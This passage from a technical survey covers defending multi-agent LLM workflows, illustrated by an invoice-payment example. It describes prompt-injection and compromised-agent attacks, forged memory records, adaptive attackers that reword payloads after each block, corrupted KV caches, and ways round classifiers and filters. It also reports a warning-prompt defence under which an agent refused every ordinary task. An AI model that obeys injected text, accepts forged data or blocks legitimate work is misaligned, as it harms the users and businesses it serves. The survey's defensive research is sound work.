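Code can also raise a label from U to T after a check, which is called endorsement. If `bank_account` matches the account that staff have confirmed for that supplier, the code can mark it T. The same could work for `amount` if the company keeps purchase orders. Each check needs an independent source that someone maintains, and free text rarely has one. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might instead upgrade a document after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, but they caution against relying too heavily on these classifiers.

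The last remedy is to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, a person can approve each action separately or endorse the email once, after which the agent can do all ten. The paper's agent, Prudentia, takes the labels and policies into account when planning. On AgentDojo, it reduced requests to a person by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system.

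That count comes from runs without attacks and assumes that the person always says yes, so it measures the person's workload, not how carefully they check. Endorsing a document is riskier than approving one action, because a sentence the person overlooks can influence everything the agent does next. The invoice company would do better to have staff endorse a single account number than a supplier's whole email.

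### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce the rules

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, are built around a single planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and the interpreter stores each value with a tag that records its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

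Text on a web page can't change the plan, because the planning model never sees it, but it can change the data the plan uses. Ji and colleagues showed this with a case in which a homeowner asked CaMeL to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and the planned call gave the attacker access. A policy requiring a trusted source for the ID would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's honest request, since the real ID came from the same message.

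FIDES lets the planning model adapt as it goes. When a tool returns something less trusted than the model's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts what it can do.

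Costa and colleagues checked AgentDojo's results by hand and removed attacks that the benchmark had misclassified. They counted 152 successful injections against the basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on, so hiding data in variables isn't enough without the policy. Hiding the data does recover some of the lost usefulness. With the checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 37.5% for the basic agent. These figures are for GPT-4o, and the stronger reasoning model o1 did better in FIDES.

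### Systems with several agents

Ji and colleagues' own defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that no agent can waive. Each agent, tool and database gets a fixed label in advance, such as "trusted" or "unfiltered". As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of their messages and tool calls and checks it against rules about paths. One rule denies any sensitive tool call at the end of a path that starts from an unverified agent, however many trusted agents lie in between. This rule targets the confused deputy. In the researchers' example, a malicious browser agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the call.

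No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two single-agent benchmarks, but the only evidence that it protects multi-agent systems is that one case study. Ji and colleagues also measured SEAgent's usefulness and cost with groups of five and nine agents, but they didn't use labels or enforce policies in those runs.

Label spread is a problem for path rules too. In the invoice workflow, every payment lies on a path that starts with a stranger's email, so SEAgent's rule against untrusted external content would deny them all. The company could change the rule to ask a person, but SEAgent lets that person answer "Always allow this pattern". An employee who chose this to clear legitimate invoices faster would also allow the thief's payments. Ji and colleagues' remedy for two false alarms has a similar weakness, because they suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted even though anyone can edit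 Wikipedia.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) builds the rules into a programming language. In its system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing a short Haskell program, and a type checker rejects any program that doesn't fit the types the developer has allowed. The invoice company could define a type called `ConfirmedAccount` that only a lookup in its own list can produce, and a payment function that accepts only that type. If a program tried to pay an account number copied from an email, the type checker would reject it before it ran.

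ELBA tracks labels with an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label for each computation. As an agent reads less trusted data, its privilege drops to match. This policy is known as the low watermark, and Zhou and colleagues cite Biba for it. An agent can create sub-agents under the same or stricter restrictions, but it can't loosen them.

Four recent models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, resisted all of AgentDojo's ordinary injections in a simulated Slack workspace even without these policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which the attacker's instructions replaced those of any sub-agent that received injected text. This is close to the assumption that one agent is already compromised. Between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing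 the number of tasks Opus 4.8 completed under attack from 557 of 735 to 312.

The four systems differ in how they treat several agents and shared memory:

| System | Several agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | One planner with a quarantined helper | Tags belong to one interpreter's variables |
| FIDES | One planner with a quarantined helper | Labels belong to one planner's variables |
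| SEAgent | Path rules cover chains of agents | Each agent has a separate memory |
| ELBA | Sub-agents inherit their parent's limits | Not part of its three case studies |

None of them is ready to use on a record that five agents read and write. SEAgent could treat the record as a database, but a database has one fixed label. With the label "unfiltered", SEAgent would block any payment that followed a read, and with the label "trusted", it would accept the false account number as trusted data. The invoice company would have to add labels for each field and have the orchestration layer update them at every write.

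### Tracing influence afterwards

A different approach is to examine a finished run and work out what influenced each action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called NeuroTaint. It reads the run's log and builds a graph from each untrusted source, through tool calls and memory, to each sensitive action. When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source's label with it and restores the label when an agent retrieves the entry, even days later.

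For each sensitive action, the system first looks for traces of the source's content. Where possible, it plants a unique marker in the source text and later searches for that marker. It then looks for copied fragments, and finally compares meanings to catch paraphrases. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained neutral text. This last step is meant to catch a web page that changes which tool an agent uses without any of the page's words appearing in the result.

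The researchers built a test of 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the attacker's content reaches or triggers the sensitive action. The other half have no such influence, though many include both a source and an action. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Each scenario ran five times, and the majority result counted. The baseline was a detector modelled on FIDES.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
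|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Flows across sessions or agents found, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Harmless same-topic cases flagged, out of 14 | 14 | 9 |

The third row is the most relevant to shared state. In one of these cases, an agent stores a confidential sales forecast in memory on day one. On day four, in a new session, it retrieves the note and puts the figures in a report. The baseline has access only to the second session, which doesn't contain the source. NeuroTaint restores the label along with the note and connects the two sessions.

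The comparison makes FIDES look worse than it is. The FIDES baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be a problem with how it was connected to them. FIDES is also designed to block actions as they happen, and many of the cases counted as false alarms are ones where a cautious rule stops an action because untrusted text might have influenced it. If the labels had followed the data into memory, the same rule should have caught most of the cross-session flows, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

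The last row shows that NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every case in which a harmless output happened to share a topic with the untrusted source. This could be a problem for the invoice company, because such overlaps would be common in a workflow where the email, web page, note and approval all concern the same supplier.

### Why a model's judgement gives no guarantee

NeuroTaint succeeded in 187 of 200 scenarios, but the researchers fixed those scenarios in advance. An attacker who knows how the tool works can reword a page until its semantic similarity falls below the threshold. The final step relies on a model's prediction of what another model would have done, and the confidence score is the first model's own estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects more generally that a model used as a monitor has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the policy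 every time.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how such a judgement can fail, although their example concerns privacy rather than integrity. They attacked a defence whose prompt told an agent to check a person's identity and consent whenever it received a request for information. In one attack, the attacker asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent didn't treat this as a request for information, so it didn't run the checks. The defence leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks it was designed for, and 44% to 76% under the new ones.

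Their alternative, FlowSeal, labels private records by origin and puts a check in the code that handles every outgoing write, so the agent can't skip the check by misunderstanding a request. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. FlowSeal still uses a model to compare the private records with the proposed output, but that model isn't given the conversation, which makes it harder for an attacker to mislead.

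The join rule for integrity labels avoids the problem because it does not depend on the text's content. However persuasive a web page is, it keeps the label U, as does anything an agent writes after reading it, unless a permitted endorsement raises the label. This guarantee holds only if the original labels are right and every write passes through the code that updates labels. The company could use labels to decide whether the Payer may act, and keep a tool like NeuroTaint for investigations. If the company learned on Thursday that a web page had misled the Researcher on Monday, the tool could suggest which later entries to examine first. The company would still need the labels to identify which entries might be affected, including any the tool had missed.

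## How do you test a design, and what gets past the checks?

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls one agent. A tester can simulate this by replacing one agent with a program they control, running the workflow, and repeating the test for every other agent. The results show what an attacker could achieve after compromising each agent, but not how likely a compromise is.

Engineers call this approach fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes it as a standard way to evaluate dependable systems, because many failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example in which a mock worker returns a made-up citation and the test checks whether the system rejects it.

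*TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, simulates a compromised agent by adding malicious instructions to its prompt. This is easier to set up than replacing the agent with a program that always writes what the tester chose. But the model may ignore the instructions or carry them out badly, and the tester could then mistake a failed attack for a safe design.

### Replacing the invoice agents one at a time

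The invoice company should run the test on a copy of the workflow, with every rule switched on and a mock bank. For each agent, the tester lists the most harmful actions its role allows and has the program try them. The false Reader enters the wrong account, inflates the amount, and changes the account after approval. The false Researcher writes reassuring lies in `supplier_notes`, and the false Reviewer approves everything. The false Coordinator names the Payer too early, and the false Payer requests the same payment twice. Each program should also try to write to fields it doesn't own, to check that the code enforces the table of owners.

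The closest published test, in *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulated finance system with seven specialist agents. Each request runs twice from the same database state, once normally and once with an attack, such as a compromised agent that lowers a risk rating. The clean run gives the tester a baseline for comparison and also helps with detection. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) found that even a frontier model could rarely detect a bypassed guardrail from the record of a single run.

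The company can record its results in a table like this one:

| Agent the tester controls | Permissions misused | Decisions changed | Detected, by which check and when | Ordinary invoices paid correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | | | | |
| Reader | | | | |
| Researcher | | | | |
| Reviewer | | | | |
| Payer | | | | |
| Coordinator | | | | |
| Reader, plus a hostile web page | | | | |

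Each cell should give a count and the number of runs, because the remaining agents can respond differently each time. If no theft occurs in 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%:

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a design that fails in 5.8% of runs would still pass all 50 about one time in 20.

The first column of results should come from the mock bank's records, not from what the agents report. For runs that stop partway, the tester can use the outcome stages from Hagag and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which property they are protecting and verify an attack's consequence before calling it a system-level risk.

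In tests by Rahman and colleagues, an attack could count as successful without doing much harm. It counted if the compromised agent acted, no defence blocked the run and the system completed the task. With no defence, a compromised risk assessor succeeded in 88% of 50 attack runs and a compromised financial analyst in 44%. A separate impact score, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31 for the risk assessor and 0.05 for the analyst.

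They also measure amplification, which is how far all the agents' outputs deviate from the clean run, divided by the deviation of the compromised agent alone. For the compromised analyst, a defence called IntegrityGuard lowered this ratio:

without the defence: 0.55 / 0.16 = 3.4

with the defence: 0.55 / 0.36 = 1.5

The total deviation stayed at 0.55 even though successful attacks fell from 44% to 6%. A likely reason is that a blocked run also deviates from a clean one. The invoice company would learn more by counting wrong payments than by measuring total deviation.

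The last column matters because a system can prevent attacks by blocking legitimate work. Across three scenarios with one compromised specialist, IntegrityGuard reduced attack success from 58% to 25%, but the share of harmless requests let through also fell, from 100% to 67%. *Kairos* (2026) reports two defences that allowed few attacks on a set of open-ended tasks, but the systems using them completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of the tasks under attack.

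### A test of 14 attacks and four defences

A different kind of test leaves every agent in place and sends hostile text into the system. Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 attack vectors this way in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. Their system used six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

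They tested four defences:

- **Message signing** adds a signature and a record of earlier contributors to each message between agents.
- **Sanitising** checks the structure and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- **Limited tool access** gives each agent only the tools its role needs.
- **Anomaly detection** flags messages that don't fit the expected workflow.

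The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column is the average across the four types of attack, weighted by the number of vectors in each.

| Defence | User's request | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
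| Sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Limited tool access | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Paul and Nandy give the overall rate with all four defences as 4.2%, but their figures for the four types average 3.2%. Either way, the defences work much better together than alone, because each mainly blocks a different route. Sanitising reduced the overall rate most. Limited tool access reduced it least, although it stopped every attempt in the test to use a tool outside an agent's role.

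The researchers tested 50 payloads per vector, 700 in all, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported each vector's highest rate across the three models. The models date from 2024, so the 31.2% is a poor guide to current ones. The researchers reworded failed payloads to get past the agents' prompts, but then kept the set fixed, so the attacks didn't adapt to the four defences. They don't report how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed, only that the sanitiser's classifier had a 2.3% false positive rate and that the defences added 4.7% to the running time.

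The message-signing result is the least likely to carry over to the invoice workflow. Paul and Nandy's explanation is that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but a Reader steered by hostile text would sign with its own key. The recorded list of contributors could still help if the receiving agent's code rejects messages that depend on an untrusted source. A company that replaced the Reader and gave the replacement the Reader's key would find out whether it was relying on the signatures or on the list of contributors.

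### Testing every path in the running system

A control can work on one path through a system and be missing from another. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that agents can share. They tested the live service through the interface its customers use.

Provenance worked well. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, and reconstructed all 50 with the correct writer at every step. They had to stay below the service's limit of ten writes a second, because earlier, faster runs had lost parts of some chains when the service rejected writes.

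Access control was less reliable. MemClaw divides a customer's agents into groups called fleets, and an agent needs a certain trust level to read another fleet's entries. An agent below that level could still fetch such an entry if it had the entry's ID. The service identified the agent correctly, but the code for this one kind of request checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The developers fixed the flaw the next day, and the service then refused all 36 forbidden reads in a new test.

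Searches went through different code and gave mixed results. In one experiment, where the key gave access to all of the customer's data and the search named a fleet, 72 of 164 probes returned an entry outside the reader's scope. In another, with different entries and queries, none of 80 searches from other fleets returned one. A tester who had run only the second experiment would have concluded that searches returned only entries within the reader's scope.

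MemClaw also had two checks that were sound individually but ran in the wrong order. A duplicate filter rejects a new entry whose text is too similar to an existing one. A contradiction check, which runs after the entry is saved, marks an older entry as outdated when a newer one conflicts with it. The contradiction check worked in all 90 cases where both conflicting entries passed the filter. But the filter rejected 206 of 400 writes before the contradiction check could run. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rejections came from repetitive test data.

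A filter that rejects near-duplicates could help an attacker who writes first. Suppose a compromised agent stores "Supplier 17 uses the account ending in 7731". An employee later adds "Supplier 17 uses the account ending in 2209". The two sentences are almost identical, so the filter might reject the correction as a duplicate and leave the false account in place.

An early version of the test also missed the contradiction mark in all 200 cases, because it checked the service's immediate reply and the service adds the mark later. Rereading the entries after a delay gave the right answer. The same group built MemClaw and the test, and used a single customer account, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

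The invoice company should therefore try each forbidden action by every route in its running system. For a write to `approval`, the routes include an ordinary update, a `Command`, an operator's edit, a restored checkpoint and direct access to the database. For reads, they include the prompt, search, a request by ID and any cache. The company should also test sequences, such as a false account followed by a correction. Existing tools may not cover all of this. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can inject faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, but its support for memory faults is still in development.

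### Well-formed lies

A false value can have the right type, the right author and an allowed format. In *Structure Is Not Security*, a conference talk about agent memory stored as a graph of typed entries, Truta (2026) argues that checking structure therefore gives false assurance.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how well current models detect such lies. They asked coding agents 180 questions about invented facts whose answers were in a store of files. They then planted a forged record with two clues that it was fake. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

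When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself in Claude Code, it accepted a forged correction notice 31 times out of 180 when two clues pointed to the forgery, and 175 times when both were removed. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol accepted the notice 172 times even with the clues. A strong model can detect a forgery only if the forger leaves clues. An explicit instruction addressed to automated readers, the usual form of prompt injection, failed in every set-up where the researchers tried it.

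Delegation made even careless forgeries more effective. Opus 5 accepted a set of five forged documents once in 180 trials when it read them itself, and 75 times when the weaker Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back. Only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned the forgery's missing provenance. There were no failures when Opus 5 was also the sub-agent. The invoice company should therefore test the model that reads the emails, not just the strongest model in the workflow.

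*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes a similar loss. When agents pass on a claim that someone authorised an action, they may drop the fact that nobody verified it, which sharply increases approval of risky actions. The paper recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. An endorsed integrity label on `bank_account` would do this, as long as code removed the label whenever the account changed.

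The main defence against a well-formed lie is to compare it with an independent source, such as the confirmed accounts or the purchase orders. The company has no such source for checking the Researcher's notes, so it could let a note delay a payment but never count in favour of one. A hostile web page could then hold up an invoice but couldn't help get one approved.

### A compromised Reviewer

If an attacker controls the Reviewer, its "yes" comes from the right agent and matches the current supplier, account and amount, so it passes the ownership rule and the invariants. The Reviewer is a particularly useful agent to control. In Rahman and colleagues' test, attacks through a compromised risk assessor succeeded about twice as often as attacks through either of the other two agents when each was compromised on its own. IntegrityGuard, which uses a model to compare an agent's output with its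 task and tool results, still let through 50% of the attacks that used the risk assessor. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that when an orchestrator accepts one agent's answer without cross-checking, whoever controls that agent controls the result.

Adding a model to check the Reviewer creates another agent that text can mislead. *Kaer* (2026), a system that revises its plan when a subtask fails, limits the damage by allowing its checker only to accept a result or choose from a fixed list of failure messages. A malicious agent can't use the checker to pass its own text to the planner, but it may still persuade the checker to make the wrong choice. Most of the attacks that still succeeded got the checker to reject a result, so that the planner gave the subtask to a more capable agent.

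Separation of duties is a stronger defence. In accounting, this means the person who sets up a supplier's bank account can't also approve payments to it. The invoice company already does this in part, because staff confirm accounts and no agent can edit the list. A compromised Reviewer can still approve a false or inflated invoice, but the money can only go to a real supplier's account. To receive it, the attacker would need to be a supplier or have an accomplice at one.

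Limits on payments would reduce what such a supplier could take. Suppose any invoice above 5,000 euros needs a person's approval. The supplier could split a 20,000-euro fraud into five invoices of 4,000 euros, so the company also needs a limit on the total per supplier per week. With a weekly limit of 8,000 euros, a fraud that goes unnoticed for two weeks costs at most 16,000 euros. Holding each payment for a day would give staff time to cancel it.

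The agents' work can also mislead a person. Nguyen and colleagues describe a chain of agents that analyse a risk, check compliance and recommend approval before a human reviews the result. One compromised agent can inflate a confidence score or remove a warning, and the later approvers accept its work without checking it. The employee should therefore look at the invoice and the purchase order and decide before seeing the Reviewer's verdict, for the same reason that two reviewers should decide separately.

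### Cases the rules leave out

The induction argument guarantees only that the written rules hold. Suppose the supplier resends a paid invoice with a new invoice number. The account is on the confirmed list, the amount is plausible, and the Reviewer approves it. The payment's unique number doesn't help, because the workflow treats this as a new payment. The company pays twice for one delivery even though every rule holds.

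Defences that track where data came from have the same weakness. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new injections to test existing defences, notes that CaMeL is immune to reworded attacks only when its policies are correctly specified. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) combined a confirmation requirement with checks on the arguments of each tool call. This reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 4.3% to 0.5%. The remaining breach involved passwords, which were outside the conditions the defence was designed for.

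Test cases drawn from the rules won't reveal what the rules omit. The invoice company would do better to collect old frauds, disputes and accounting errors, and run each one through the workflow. It can also reverse the default, so that code pays only invoices that match an open purchase order and sends the rest to a person. The duplicate invoice would then go to a person, because the first payment would have closed the order. Comparing bank payments with deliveries each month could catch cases nobody anticipated, but only after the company had paid.

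### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who sees a defence at work can look for a way round it. Fixed tests miss this. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), frontier models have also saturated the fixed benchmarks since autumn 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change after each attempt. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate averaged 21.7% across defences for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

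Yin tested four simple defences on a single agent over seven rounds. After each block, the attacker received the reason and rewrote the attack.

| Defence | Attack success, fixed | Attack success by round 7 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious words | 20% | 83% | 20 of 20 |
| Checks on each tool call's arguments | 7% | 30% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning in the agent's prompt | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
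| Confirmation recorded by the platform | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |

The last two rows have the same attack success for different reasons. With the warning, safety depended on the model's behaviour, and the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks. With the confirmation requirement, the attacker got the model to propose the harmful action in 83% of cases by the last round, but the code blocked it each time because the platform had no record of a confirmation. The attacker had no way to write that record, so rewording the attack couldn't get past the check.

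Attackers can then target the record. Yin cites a similar defence in which the attack success rate rose from zero to 8.8% when 10% of the confirmations were forged. Even a genuine confirmation shows only that someone authorised the action, and they may have been wrong to do so.

The invoice workflow also gives a rejected agent a short reason so that it can correct an honest mistake. A tester should use these reasons to refine each attack, as an attacker would, make as many attempts as the workflow allows, and record how often each successive attempt succeeds. If the attacks keep improving, the company could return vaguer reasons or stop the agent sooner. If they all fail, the attacking program may just have been poor. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, reports that its adaptive attacker received no signal it could learn from, and rightly does not count the failed runs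 as evidence of robustness.

### Agents that share hidden model state

The checks on shared state rely on code being able to read what one agent passes to another. Some experimental systems pass the model's internal state instead of readable messages. As a language model reads text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. One agent can pass this cache to another that runs the same model. The cache can carry more information than a short message, but it is made up of large arrays of numbers that nobody can read as text.

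In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied teams in which several specialists each held part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sent a short text and its KV cache to a final agent, which combined them. On 65 questions, teams running Qwen3-4B answered 34% correctly with shared caches and 23% with text alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains were similar with a larger model and on a second set of questions.

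The researchers then corrupted one specialist's cache. Replacing part of it with random numbers reduced correct answers from 32% to zero, even though the specialist's text could still look normal. A verifier that read only the text raised accuracy only to 15%. A check for unusually large numbers in the cache caught this attack every time. But an attacker with full access to the model could keep the numbers within the normal range and still reduce accuracy to 8%. The check caught none of the 65 caches corrupted this way.

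Signing each cache helped with a narrower problem, tampering after the specialist sends it. The signature check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, but it can't detect a malicious cache signed by a compromised specialist.

The invoice company can avoid this risk by passing only readable fields between agents. If it did share caches for speed, a corrupted one from the Reader might make the Reviewer more likely to approve while every visible field looked normal. The payment tool should therefore check the account against the confirmed account and the amount against the purchase order, neither of which a cache can alter.
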